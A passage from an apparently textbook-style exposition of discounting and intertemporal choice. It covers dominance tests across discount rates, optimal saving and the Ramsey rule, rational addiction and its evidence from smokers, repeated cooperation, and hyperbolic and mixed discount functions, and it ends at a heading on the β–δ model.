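An exponential agent can't have weights like that, so exponential agents agree in some cases where the partial-sum test fails. Take the differences (2, −5, 5, −2), whose running sums are 2, −3, 2 and 0. Someone with weights of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 gets a total of −2.1. But for an exponential agent,

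2 − 5δ + 5δ² − 2δ³ = 2(1 − δ)³ + δ(1 − δ)² + δ²(1 − δ),

and every term on the right is positive when δ is between 0 and 1. The numbers in front of the terms, including a zero for the missing δ³, are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Mathematicians call them Bernstein coefficients, after Sergei Bernstein, who studied this way of writing polynomials in the 1910s. If none is negative and at least one is positive, the first action is better at every positive rate.

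The Bernstein coefficients are running sums with extra weight on the early periods. For differences c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₃, they are c₀, 3c₀ + c₁, 3c₀ + 2c₁ + c₂ and c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃. Any project that passes the partial-sum test also passes the Bernstein test.

| Differences | Running sums | Bernstein coefficients | Better at every rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −1, −1, −2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 0, 1 | 4, 15, 20, 9, 1 | Yes |
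| 2, −5, 5, −2 | 2, −3, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 2, −5, 5 | 2, −3, 2 | 2, −1, 2 | Yes |
| −1, 5, −6 (the concert) | −1, 4, −2 | −1, 3, −2 | No |

The differences in the third row come from comparing a project that costs $10 million and returns $5 million and then $8 million with one that costs $12 million and returns $10 million and then $3 million. At a rate of 5 per cent, their present values are about $2 million and $250,000. The first project is also ahead at all other rates, so it dominates, although the Bernstein test is inconclusive.

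To detect this, Foster and Mitra add a period in which the projects do not differ. The total is the same, but the coefficients of (2, −5, 5, 0) are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the test now succeeds. Each new coefficient between the two ends is the sum of two neighbours in the old list, so we don't need to start the calculation again. Foster and Mitra prove that if one project is strictly better at every positive rate, the test will succeed once we have added enough zeros.

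The theorem gives no limit on how many zeros might be needed. For (1, −6, 10, 1), sixteen are needed because the discounted total comes close to zero at some rates. If the first project doesn't dominate, the test never succeeds, and adding zeros doesn't show why. For a practical decision, it may be easier to plot the discounted total against the discount factor, as Foster and Mitra also suggest.

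They consider their criterion reasonably applicable, but they do not measure how often real projects satisfy it. Fisher tried hard to persuade his readers that dominance was not the norm. Dominance becomes more likely if we consider only a limited range of rates. For instance, the project (−6, 8) has a higher present value than (−2, 3) at any compound rate below 25 per cent, so people who disagree about whether to use 5 or 8 per cent can still agree to choose (−6, 8).

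### The building blocks of agreement

Chambers and Echenique describe what all such improvements have in common. They start with a few simple changes to a stream of well-being that every exponential agent accepts:

| Change | Discounted value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | 1 | Add a point now |
| (1, −1) | 1 − δ | Move a point one period earlier |
| (1, −2, 1) | (1 − δ)² | Take two points from the middle period and put one before it and one after |
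| (1, −3, 3, −1) | (1 − δ)³ | No simple meaning |

The list continues with higher powers of 1 − δ. These values are all non-negative when δ is between 0 and 1, even if the whole change happens later. Any sum of positive multiples of these changes is therefore an improvement at every rate. Chambers and Echenique prove the converse, that if one stream is at least as good as another at every discount factor from 0 to 1, such sums can come arbitrarily close to the difference between them. The theorem also covers infinite streams if the absolute values of their entries have a finite sum.

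The earlier tests show how to build particular improvements. The running sums 4, 3, 2, 0 and 1 give a recipe that uses only the first two kinds of change. Move 4 points from the second period to the first, 3 from the third to the second and 2 from the fourth to the third, then add 1 point in the fifth. The result is (4, −1, −1, −2, 1). The Bernstein coefficients of (2, −5, 5, −2) give another:

2 × (1, −3, 3, −1) + (0, 1, −2, 1) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (2, −5, 5, −2)

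Exponential agents like the change (1, −2, 1) because their weights fall by less each period, so moving a point one period earlier gains more weight than moving another point one period later loses. *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* compares their agreement about such changes with the agreement among all risk-averse people about spreading out a gamble's possible results while keeping the average the same. Risk-averse people dislike that spread, though, while exponential agents like spreading well-being over time. The points measure well-being, so this does not mean that anyone would prefer an uneven income.

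If several exponential agents all rank one action at least as high as another, so does anyone whose discount function is an average of theirs. For that person, the difference in total discounted well-being between the two actions is an average of the agents' differences, none of which is negative.

If everyone's discount factor δ lies between a and b, Chambers and Echenique replace δ and 1 − δ with δ − a and b − δ, which are never negative in that range. With a = 0.8, the change (−0.8, 1) becomes an improvement because everyone in the group would give up 0.8 points now for 1 point next period. Subtracting Foster and Mitra's project (−2, 3) from their project (−6, 8) gives (−4, 5), which is five times this change. The concert's discounted total is 6(δ − ⅓)(½ − δ), so the concert is a basic improvement for a group whose daily discount factors all lie between ⅓ and ½.

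### When the effects are uncertain

If the signal measures well-being, the same tests apply to risky actions, using the expected difference signal, as with the 70 per cent chance of a benefit from training.

People may also disagree about how much risk to take when streams of money are uncertain. In *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, Whitmeyer (2026) proposes discounting each possible stream and then finding the sure amount that is as good as the resulting gamble. One uncertain stream is better for everyone if its sure amount is at least as high at every discount rate and for every attitude to risk in the family he considers. When nothing is uncertain, attitudes to risk make no difference, and only the discounted totals need to be compared.

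Dietz and Matei (2015), in *Spaces for agreement*, apply attitudes to risk to each period separately. Their broadest case allows any declining discount function and any utility function for money that never decreases. Their test adds up, period by period, the probability of receiving no more than a given amount. One prospect dominates another if its sum is never higher, for any amount and any number of periods, and is lower at least once. This applies the partial-sum test to the chances of a poor result. We can rank more prospects if we exclude people who seek risk for its own sake.

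Dietz and Matei's first worked example does not meet this condition, although they present it as a case of dominance. It has four equally likely outcomes in each of five periods. In the first three periods, seven of the twelve results of the supposedly better prospect are −2 or worse, compared with six for the other. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 who cares only whether each period's result is above −2 would choose the other prospect. The discrepancy arises because Dietz and Matei add up each outcome's cash over time before comparing the two prospects, instead of comparing what people receive in each period.

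An action can also fail the exact dominance test for trivial reasons. Suppose a gamble pays $1 million with a probability of 99 per cent and 50 cents otherwise, and the alternative is a certain $1. Almost anyone would take the gamble, but it does not dominate, because a person who has no use for more than a dollar prefers the certain payment. Dietz and Matei therefore define "almost" dominance, which allows small violations of the test but leaves out people with extreme preferences.

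Dietz and Matei apply their dominance test to climate policy, which economists have long disputed partly because they disagree about the discount rate. The Stern Review of 2007 discounted utility at 0.1 per cent a year, while William Nordhaus had used 3 per cent. Dietz and Matei ran a version of Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate 1,000 times, varying eight uncertain quantities such as how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide. They found no exact dominance, but they conclude that almost everyone would choose even tough limits on emissions, apart from people with arguably extreme preferences.

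This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. They say they used the same order of calculation for the climate results as for the worked examples, so the climate results have the same problem. The definition of "extreme" also depends on the time horizon. In their broadest case, a violation of 4 per cent excludes anyone for whom the steepest fall in the discount function, combined with the effect of utility, is more than 24 times the gentlest. For an exponential agent with linear utility, that ratio is e^(ρT), where T is the time horizon. Over 200 years, the result would cover only people with discount rates below about 1.6 per cent a year, so Nordhaus's 3 per cent would count as extreme.

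## How the discount rate shapes a whole course of action

The holiday and the training course each had a fixed well-being signal, so choosing meant comparing two known signals. But an action often changes what the agent can do later. Someone who spends her savings this year has less to spend next year, and someone who trains today can run further next month. The agent therefore has to choose a whole plan, and there are usually far too many plans to compare in pairs.

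### The value of a situation

Let x describe the agent's situation, such as her savings or her fitness, and let a be her current action. Her well-being signal is w(x, a), and her situation changes at the rate f(x, a). The value function V(x) is the highest total discounted well-being she can get starting from x.

Suppose she takes action a for a short time dt and then follows the best plan from wherever she ends up. She gets w(x, a)dt at once. Her situation changes by f(x, a)dt, so its value becomes V(x) + V′(x)f(x, a)dt, where V′(x) is the worth of one more unit of x. Because that value comes dt later, she multiplies it by e^(−ρdt), which is about 1 − ρdt. If a is the best action, the two parts add up to V(x). Subtracting V(x) from both sides, dropping the terms in dt² and dividing by dt gives

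ρV(x) = max over a of [w(x, a) + V′(x)f(x, a)].

The first term in the brackets is her well-being now. The second is the value of the change in her situation, which is negative if she is using something up. She chooses the action that makes their sum largest. The left side is the normalised total of the best plan, which is the constant level of well-being that would be just as good if it lasted for ever.

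This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. It replaces a search through whole plans with one choice in each situation. The discount rate affects that choice through V′(x). An impatient agent cares less about what an extra unit of x will bring her later, so she gives up less well-being now to get it.

Ekeland and colleagues apply the equation to an economy that accumulates capital and give the standard way to check a solution. If a smooth function V satisfies the equation, and the actions derived from it lead to a steady state where V equals the discounted total of staying there, those actions are the best plan. This check relies on exponential weights, since an agent with other weights may later abandon the plan.

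### Using up a fixed stock

Suppose a woman has £100,000 in a box and no other income. She spends c pounds a year, and her well-being signal is w = ln c, so each doubling of her spending adds the same amount of well-being. The stock x shrinks at the speed c, and the equation becomes

ρV(x) = max over c of [ln c − V′(x)c].

Spending a little more adds 1/c to the first term per extra pound and costs V′(x), so the best c is 1/V′(x). Now try V(x) = (ln x)/ρ + K, where K is a constant. Then V′(x) = 1/(ρx), and

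c = ρx.

When we substitute this back in, the equation holds for every x if K = (ln ρ − 1)/ρ. She therefore spends at a rate of ρ times the remaining stock. The stock declines as e^(−ρt), so half of it is gone after one half-life of concern.

The fraction of the money left at any date equals the discount weight on that date. With a half-life of thirty years, she starts by spending £2,310 a year and has 79 per cent of the money left after ten years. With a half-life of one year, she starts at £69,300 a year and has less than a thousandth left after ten. She never runs out at any positive discount rate, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero. At a discount rate of zero there is no best plan, since she could always gain by spending more slowly.

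### Saving and the Ramsey rule

If she can invest the money at a return r, waiting makes it grow. By spending £1 less now, she can spend £e^(rs) more after a delay of s years. If her plan is already the best one, a small shift of this kind neither helps nor hurts. Writing w′(c) for the well-being she gets from an extra pound, this means

w′(c now) = e^((r − ρ)s) × w′(c after s years).

The value of an extra pound must therefore fall at the rate r − ρ, which is the condition Samuelson used to infer utility from spending. To turn it into a statement about spending, let θ (theta) be the percentage by which w′(c) falls when c rises by 1 per cent. Then

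growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/θ.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. For w = ln c, an extra pound is worth 1/c, so θ is 1. If θ is 2, doubling her spending cuts the value of an extra pound to a quarter. She then prefers to spread her spending more evenly over her life and responds less to the gap between r and ρ. Published estimates of 1/θ average about 0.5, which implies a θ of 2, but they differ a lot between countries.

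Her wealth grows if r is above ρ and shrinks if r is below it. At a return of 4 per cent a year, money doubles in 17.3 years, so her wealth grows if her half-life of concern is longer than that and shrinks if it is shorter. With w = ln c, she still spends the share ρ of her wealth each year, whatever the return, so £100,000 at 4 per cent develops as follows.

| Half-life of concern | Spending at first, per year | Wealth after 50 years | Spending after 50 years, per year |
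|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | £2,310 | £232,700 | £5,380 |
| 17.3 years | £4,000 | £100,000 | £4,000 |
| 10 years | £6,930 | £23,100 | £1,600 |

The agent in the top row initially spends a third as much as the agent in the bottom row, but spends more than her after about 24 years. A higher θ makes spending change more slowly, but doesn't affect whether it rises or falls. With θ at 2, the agent in the top row would start by spending £3,155 a year, and her spending would grow half as fast.

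A fixed return is realistic for one saver but less so for a whole economy, where each additional machine usually adds less output than the last. Ekeland and colleagues describe a model, which they credit to Ramsey, Cass and Koopmans, where a capital stock of k produces output f(k). The extra output from one more unit of capital, f′(k), replaces r. An economy that starts with little capital builds up its stock until f′(k) falls to ρ, then keeps the stock at that level. If output is proportional to the square root of capital, halving ρ quadruples the final stock and doubles final consumption.

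They also consider an agent who gets well-being from the stock itself, as the owner of a forest might from walking in it. At a steady state,

f′(k) + (well-being from owning one more unit)/(well-being from consuming one more unit) = ρ.

The owner can keep trees whose growth rate is below her discount rate because she enjoys having them. Ekeland and colleagues prove that a best plan exists in this case only near a steady state and under a further condition on the curvature of the two functions.

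### Health, skill and other things that wear out

People also invest in skills. Suppose each unit of a skill yields b points of well-being per unit of time and wears out at the rate λ. One more unit is then worth b/(ρ + λ), like a pleasure that fades at that rate. The agent works to gain it only if the effort reduces her well-being by less than that. If each hour of practice is harder than the one before, she practices until the well-being she loses in an hour equals the value of the skill she gains in it.

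For example, suppose learning a language takes effort equivalent to 500 points. It then adds 1 point a day, or 365 a year, and this benefit halves every five years. With a half-life of concern of thirty years, the language is worth 2,257 points to her now, so she learns it, but with a half-life of one year it is worth 439, so she does not. She is indifferent when ρ = b/cost − λ, which here is 0.59 per year, or a half-life of about 14 months.

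The formula also covers bad habits. Suppose a cigarette gives a woman 2 points of pleasure, after allowing for its price, and adds a unit of bodily damage. That unit lowers her well-being by 0.2 points a year and wears off at a rate of 0.05 per year, so the discounted future loss from the cigarette is 0.2/(ρ + 0.05). If her half-life of concern is thirty years, the loss is 2.7 points and she does not smoke. If it is ten years, the loss is 1.7 points and she does.

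### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, extended this calculation to goods that change a person's desire for them. In their model, consumption adds to a stock representing the lasting physical and mental effects of past use. A person who plans ahead discounts the effect of one more unit on her later well-being at the rate ρ + λ, then adds the result to the shop price to get the "full price". Impatience lowers the full price of harmful goods and raises that of beneficial ones. Becker and Murphy therefore expect alcoholics and drug addicts to be present-oriented, and joggers and religious people to be future-oriented.

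They call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. The stock has two opposite effects on a smoker. Let g be the amount by which each unit of the stock raises the pleasure of a further cigarette, and h the amount by which it raises the yearly harm from a further unit of damage. In the version of the model that they solve exactly, with quadratic functions and a discount rate equal to the interest rate, smoking is potentially addictive if

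(ρ + 2λ)g > h.

If λ is 0.05 per year, g is 1 and h is 0.2, the condition holds for discount rates above 0.1, or half-lives below about seven years. More patient people respond to having smoked more by smoking less, because they take the growing harm into account. Someone who ignores the future entirely can become addicted whenever g is positive, but so can someone with a low discount rate if g is large enough.

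If g is larger still, the model has a tipping point. A person whose stock is above it consumes more and more, at least for a while, and a person whose stock is below it moves toward abstinence. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why relatively few people smoke just a little. The tipping point also allows a temporary shock to have a permanent effect. Their example is soldiers who took up drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped after returning home, but many did not.

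With very strong addictions, consumption jumps at the tipping point instead of changing smoothly, so the best way to quit is all at once. Becker and Murphy argue that an addict who quits "cold turkey" accepts a large short-term loss for an even larger long-term gain, and that quitting this way is not a sign of a weak will.

Becker and Murphy's discount rate can reflect a limited time to live as well as impatience. For someone who does not otherwise discount the future, they suggest the inverse of the years remaining as an approximate rate. A person with twenty years left would act roughly as if ρ were 0.05 per year. Old people would then have less reason to avoid harmful habits, though Becker and Murphy add that people who reach old age are less likely to be heavily addicted.

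### Evidence from smokers

In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported on the health risks of smoking. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that this information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent by 1975. Over the same period, smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third, although the worst consequences for them were decades away. This is good evidence that many smokers give the distant future some weight, but it does not show that they discount it exponentially, or that the people who went on smoking had a lifetime plan.

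Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, tested the prediction about impatience by estimating the demand for cigarettes separately by age and by education. Younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically. The result for education fits the theory if patient people stay in school longer. If having few years left makes older smokers more myopic, the effect was too weak to make them more myopic than younger smokers.

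In *Quantile regression analysis of the rational addiction model*, Laporte, Karimova and Ferguson found that signs of looking ahead, relative to the effect of past smoking, were strongest among light smokers and weakest among heavy smokers. This may be because impatient people smoke more, as Becker and Murphy predict, but heavy smoking might also make people less able to look ahead. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

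Most tests have looked for foresight in sales figures. The standard method is to predict this year's consumption from last year's, next year's and the current price, and to take a positive link with next year's consumption as a sign of planning. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied this method to national data and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. In Canadian data, milk looked more addictive than cigarettes. Their simulations showed that the method tends to produce false evidence of rational addiction for any good whose consumption changes slowly, because consumption is then similar from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to planning.

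The same equations should give estimates of the discount rate, but the values are often odd. Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017), in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?*, suggest that the model's mathematics may be responsible. The standard equation has many solutions that grow without limit and only one that converges. Estimates of ρ from this literature therefore deserve little confidence, even where the evidence of foresight is sound.

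In *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2021) replaced next year's consumption in the equation with next year's price. Using the same Canadian data, they found that a higher cigarette price next year was associated with lower cigarette consumption this year, and they found no reliable effect for the other three goods. The contrast between cigarettes and milk is less clear than their "No" for milk suggests, because the estimated effect of next year's milk price was twice as large as the cigarette effect, in the opposite direction, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Their theory allows effects in either direction, because people may stock up before a price rise.

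Announced taxes give a cleaner test, because smokers can know about the higher price before they pay it. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, used monthly data and cigarette tax increases that US states had passed but not yet put into effect. They found strong evidence that consumption fell after the announcement.

However, Gruber and Koszegi also showed that smokers with present bias, who give the immediate present more weight than a constant discount rate would, can react in the same way. If smokers carry out consistent plans, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to others, but if they are present-biased, it should also cover the harm they do to their later selves. Gruber and Koszegi estimate that this would raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

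Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, tested for time consistency by including past and future prices in their equation. They did not reject it in data on individual Russian smokers. The test can detect only present bias that people are unaware of, so it would not show whether smokers who expect their own lapses are time-consistent.

The best direct evidence that people plan their habits concerns a good habit, handwashing. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Habit Formation*, gave households in India soap dispensers with sensors that recorded when people used them. Monitoring and rewards increased handwashing, and the effect lasted well after they ended. The researchers also told some households in advance that the returns to washing would change. People who expected future monitoring washed their hands more beforehand, as they should if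 they know that building the habit now will benefit them later.

### Objections to the theory of addiction

Røgeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, describes theories of rational addiction as "empirically unfalsifiable" and based on wildly inaccurate assumptions that economists defend with improvised stories. The charge of unfalsifiability is too strong for the prediction about future prices, which evidence from announced taxes could have refuted. It is fairer for the theory as a whole, because stocks, stress and tipping points can explain almost any pattern of use after the fact. Dragone and Raggi, who defend the theory, concede that it assumes people can calculate the best lifetime path of consumption and know all the consequences of their actions.

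Laporte and Ferguson report in *Why Should Rational Smokers Find it Hard to Quit?* that many public health specialists also object that the theory leaves it unclear why smokers who look ahead should find it so hard to quit. Laporte and Ferguson respond by making the smoker uncertain how quickly her addiction will build up. Becker and Murphy replied more simply that a smoker who says she wants to stop but cannot is like a single person who says she wants to marry but cannot. In their view, she will do it when she finds a way that makes the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs. This explains failed attempts, but it assumes that her statement that she cannot stop is about costs, which is the point in dispute.

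In *Rational addiction theory*, Røgeberg (2010) surveyed academics who had contributed to the theory. Most considered it a success for economic reasoning and also thought the evidence for it was weak. They disagreed about what evidence would confirm it and what it implies for policy.

### When other people react

What an agent does today may change how other people treat her later. Suppose two neighbours decide each week whether to help each other. If both help, each gets 3 points that week, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. In any single week, each neighbour does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both help than if both refuse. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated every week with no known end.

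Suppose he helps until the first time she refuses, and never helps again after that. If she refuses, she gets 5 points instead of 3 this week, and 1 instead of 3 in every later week. With δ as her weekly discount factor, she gains 2 points now and loses 2δ/(1 − δ) later. Helping is at least as good for her if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ ½.

Her half-life of concern must therefore be at least a week, and so must his if she follows the same rule. The threat is credible because, once each expects the other to refuse for ever, neither can do better by helping. Patience therefore does not guarantee cooperation, since even two very patient neighbours will never help if each expects the other always to refuse.

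If he takes n weeks to notice or respond, she collects the extra 2 points n times before the losses begin. The condition becomes δⁿ ≥ ½, so her half-life of concern must be at least n weeks. A delay of n weeks affects her choice in the same way as multiplying her discount rate by n would if he responded immediately. With a weekly factor of 0.8, she helps if he responds within three weeks (0.8³ is 0.51) but not if he takes four (0.8⁴ is 0.41).

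She also needs more patience to keep helping if his retaliation is milder. If he refuses for only one week and both then go back to helping, she gains 2 points now and loses 2 a week later, so she refuses at any positive discount rate. Two weeks of retaliation are enough to keep her helping if δ is at least 0.62, and three weeks are enough if it is at least 0.54.

The relationship may also end for other reasons. If there is a 20 per cent chance each week that one of them moves away, a neighbour multiplies her discount factor by 0.8. A neighbour with a factor of 0.6 would help under the threat of permanent retaliation if both were sure to stay. The chance of a move lowers her effective factor to 0.48, so she refuses.

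## People who act as if they had several discount rates

So far, every agent has had a single discount rate. Researchers have tried to measure that rate in real people, and Frederick and colleagues call the variation between their studies "spectacular". Estimates also vary within a single study. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want after various delays instead of $15 now. The table converts their median answers to continuous yearly rates.

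| Delay | Amount as good as $15 now | Rate per year | Half-life of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | 345% | 73 days |
| One year | $50 | 120% | 7 months |
| Ten years | $100 | 19% | 3.6 years |

An exponential weight would give the same rate in every row. The simplest hyperbola, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), does not fit either, because k would have to be 4 per year for the first answer, 2.3 for the second and 0.57 for the third.

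Measured rates also depend on things other than delay. Frederick and colleagues report that Thaler's respondents were indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, which implies a rate of 139 per cent, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, which implies 29 per cent. People usually discount losses less than gains, and many would rather take a loss at once than later. In a study by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while those who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. No discount function D(t) can produce these differences, because it depends only on t.

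The evidence that rates fall with delay is also less solid than Thaler's figures suggest. Frederick and colleagues compared estimates from many studies and found lower rates over longer horizons, but the correlation vanished when they left out studies with horizons of a year or less. Daniel Read measured rates for a two-year interval and for the three eight-month intervals within it. The rates for the three shorter intervals were roughly equal, so people did not become more patient about later dates. Yet they discounted the full two years less than the three parts combined. Thaler's respondents may therefore have reacted to the length of the wait rather than to how far in the future it began.

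### Reversals

Someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Researchers have found this pattern many times in people, and also in pigeons. It violates stationarity, so no single discount rate can explain it.

Most experiments ask both questions on the same day, so the answers do not show that anyone breaks a plan. A participant may discount differently when the thirtieth day comes, as many of Halevy's students did at their later date.

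Choices about food avoid some of the difficulties with money. *Intertemporal Choice Theory* (Laibson, 2018) cites an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which people chose a snack. An overwhelming majority chose something healthy to eat the following week, but something unhealthy to eat immediately.

### Why money is a poor measure

Suppose a woman can borrow at 20 per cent a year, and an experimenter offers her $100 today or $110 in a month. Even if she cares very little about next month, she should choose the $110. She can borrow $100, spend it today, repay about $102 when the $110 arrives and keep the other $8. Her choice therefore depends on the interest rate, not on her discount rate for well-being.

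Laibson concludes that such experiments should in theory measure the interest rate, but don't seem to in practice. Few of Thaler's respondents could have faced an interest rate of 345 per cent. They may have distrusted the promise of later payment, or chosen by how similar the amounts and dates looked.

Even if people spend the money when they get it, we still have to convert it into well-being. Suppose someone is indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year. If well-being rises in proportion to money, her discount rate is 139 per cent. If it rises with the square root of money, $60 brings only twice as much well-being as $15, and the rate is 69 per cent.

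Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) therefore studied work as well as money. Work can reveal present bias. Suppose a woman must divide 50 dull tasks between two Mondays, and her discomfort on each day grows with the square of the number of tasks. She counts all later discomfort 90 per cent as much as immediate discomfort, and doesn't otherwise discount. If she decides well in advance, both Mondays are in the future, so she assigns 25 tasks to each. But when the first Monday arrives, she will want to do about 24 and leave 26 for the second.

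In *Working over Time*, participants were much more present-biased about work than about money, where their choices were nearly consistent. Those who were more present-biased about work were also more likely to want a commitment that would bind them later. This is stronger evidence than answers to a pair of hypothetical questions, because the researchers followed the same people over time.

Experimenters often carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, and this uncertainty may make people look less present-biased than they are. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or just before they were due to start. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain.

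### What shopping records show

Economists can also test the exponential model on ordinary purchases without assuming a particular utility function. If an exponential discounter buys more of a good next year than this year, its price must be lower next year, after allowing for interest, because each extra unit is worth less to her than the one before and discounting reduces its value further. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) extends this reasoning to chains of purchases and gives a condition that holds exactly when an exponential discounter could have made them all.

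Gauthier (2024), in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency*, tested 494 American households using two years of supermarket records from the early 1990s. No household fitted exponential discounting exactly, so he scored each one by how far he had to relax the test for it to pass. A score of 0.8 means that the household's choices fit the model if we treat every alternative basket as 25 per cent more expensive than it was. The average score was 0.80 and the highest was 0.96. When he ignored timing and tested only whether households chose sensibly between goods, the average rose to 0.96, so most of the failure came from timing.

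His average discount factor was 0.877 per four-week period, which implies a half-life of about 21 weeks. That seems too short for people who save or repay loans. The goods included coffee and sugar, which people can store, so the date of purchase may be weak evidence of when anyone enjoyed them.

Errors in the data could also explain part of the failure. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) found that 84.3 per cent of single-person households failed an exact test of exponential discounting, but that a test allowing for measurement error did not reject the model. This does not confirm exponential discounting, particularly with few periods per household, but it makes it risky to treat every failure of an exact test as a failure of the model.

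### An average of several rates

An agent's discount function may be an average of exponentials,

D(t) = p₁e^(−ρ₁t) + p₂e^(−ρ₂t) + ...,

where the shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one. Multiplying by w(t) and integrating gives her objective, p₁U(ρ₁) + p₂U(ρ₂) + .... It is the same average of the discounted totals, so we can reuse the transforms we already have.

Her effective discount rate at delay t is the speed at which D(t) is falling, as a fraction of D(t):

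(p₁ρ₁e^(−ρ₁t) + p₂ρ₂e^(−ρ₂t) + ...) / (p₁e^(−ρ₁t) + p₂e^(−ρ₂t) + ...).

The effective rate at delay t is an average of the rates, each weighted by how much of its initial weight remains after discounting. At t = 0 it equals the average under the initial weights. The weights on high rates shrink fastest, so the effective rate falls with delay and approaches the lowest rate in the mixture.

Suppose half the weight is discounted at a rate of 1 per day and half at 0.05 per day. The table compares this mixture with a hyperbola that starts at the same effective rate.

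| Delay in days | Mixture: weight | Mixture: rate per day | Hyperbola: weight | Hyperbola: rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.315 | 0.656 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.174 | 0.488 | 0.256 |
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.058 | 0.276 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.303 | 0.050 | 0.160 | 0.084 |

An agent with this mixture prefers 6 points now to 10 points in two days, because the later points are worth only 10 × 0.520 = 5.2. If both rewards are delayed by another ten days, the 6 points are worth 1.82 and the 10 points 2.74, so she prefers to wait. Her preference switches when the smaller reward is about 11 hours away.

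The 6 points are always better under the impatient half of the mixture, which has a discount rate of 1, and the 10 points are always better under the patient half, which has a rate of 0.05. After ten days, however, the impatient half has almost no weight left, so the choice follows from the patient half.

The same thing can happen with the party and the training session. If she gives half the weight to a discount rate of 1 per day and half to a rate of 0.01, the party tonight is worth (3.33 + 4.98)/2 = 4.15 points and training is worth (−0.42 + 7.10)/2 = 3.34, so she goes to the party. For an evening a week from now, the party is worth 2.32 points and training 3.31, so she plans to train. But if she applies the same mixture next week, measuring delays from that evening, she will go to the party again. This kind of reversal can happen only if the two options have a break-even rate.

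A mixture can also contain a continuous range of rates. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, then

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−ρ/k) e^(−ρt) dρ = 1/(1 + kt).

This is another Laplace transform, this time of the distribution of rates, and it gives exactly the hyperbola that psychologists use to describe choices. The hyperbola's effective discount rate, k/(1 + kt), falls toward zero because the distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero. For the same reason, the discounted total of a permanent improvement is infinite, so the hyperbola needs a finite horizon or further discounting.

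### Unknown risks

An agent may have a mixed discount function because she does not know the hazard she faces. Peter Sozou (1998) considered a constant hazard of unknown size. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) explain in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* that if the possible values of this hazard follow an exponential distribution, the expected weight is hyperbolic.

This can explain answers given on a single day, but it explains broken plans poorly. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1 per day or 0.05 per day, which gives the mixture in the table. If the reward is still available after ten days, the hazard is almost certainly not 1, because at that rate a reward would last ten days only about once in 22,000 times. Having learned this, the agent will wait for the 10 points, as she planned. She will keep reversing her choices only if she forgets what she has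 learned or if each choice involves an unfamiliar risk.

### Disagreement within a group

A group can reverse its choices even when nothing is uncertain and each member discounts consistently. Anchugina and colleagues retell an example by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv about a couple, Constantine and Patience. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience 0.8, and they choose the option with the larger sum of their discounted values. They can each have 10 points today or 15 tomorrow. Today's points are worth 20 to the couple and tomorrow's 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15.

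Weitzman (2001) applied the same averaging to the rates that economists gave in his survey. He modelled their spread with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that excludes negative rates. With the survey's mean and standard deviation, the effective rate starts at 3.96 per cent and falls to 1.9 per cent after 50 years, 1.2 per cent after 100 and 0.5 per cent after 300. A benefit 100 years away counts 12 per cent as much as one now, compared with 1.9 per cent at a constant rate of 3.96 per cent. These rates apply to the benefits of projects, not to well-being.

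If the group members are hyperbolic discounters, the most patient one matters less in the long run. Anchugina and colleagues prove that an average of hyperbolas eventually behaves like a hyperbola whose k is the harmonic mean of the members' values. If k is 1 for half the group and 0.05 for the other half, that mean is about 0.095, nearly twice the k of the more patient half.

The couple could become consistent by using the geometric mean of their discount functions instead. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021) argue for this mean in *Decreasing Impatience*, partly because it preserves time consistency. It gives Constantine and Patience a constant discount factor of √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, so they take the 10 points whether the choice is near or distant.

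The drawback is that they may reject something they both want. Suppose a change would give the couple 41 points today, take away 130 tomorrow and give them 100 the day after. The change is worth 1 point at a discount factor of either 0.5 or 0.8, so each of them would accept it alone. But it is worth −1.2 points at the factor of 0.63 they use together, so as a couple they refuse it.

### The β–δ model

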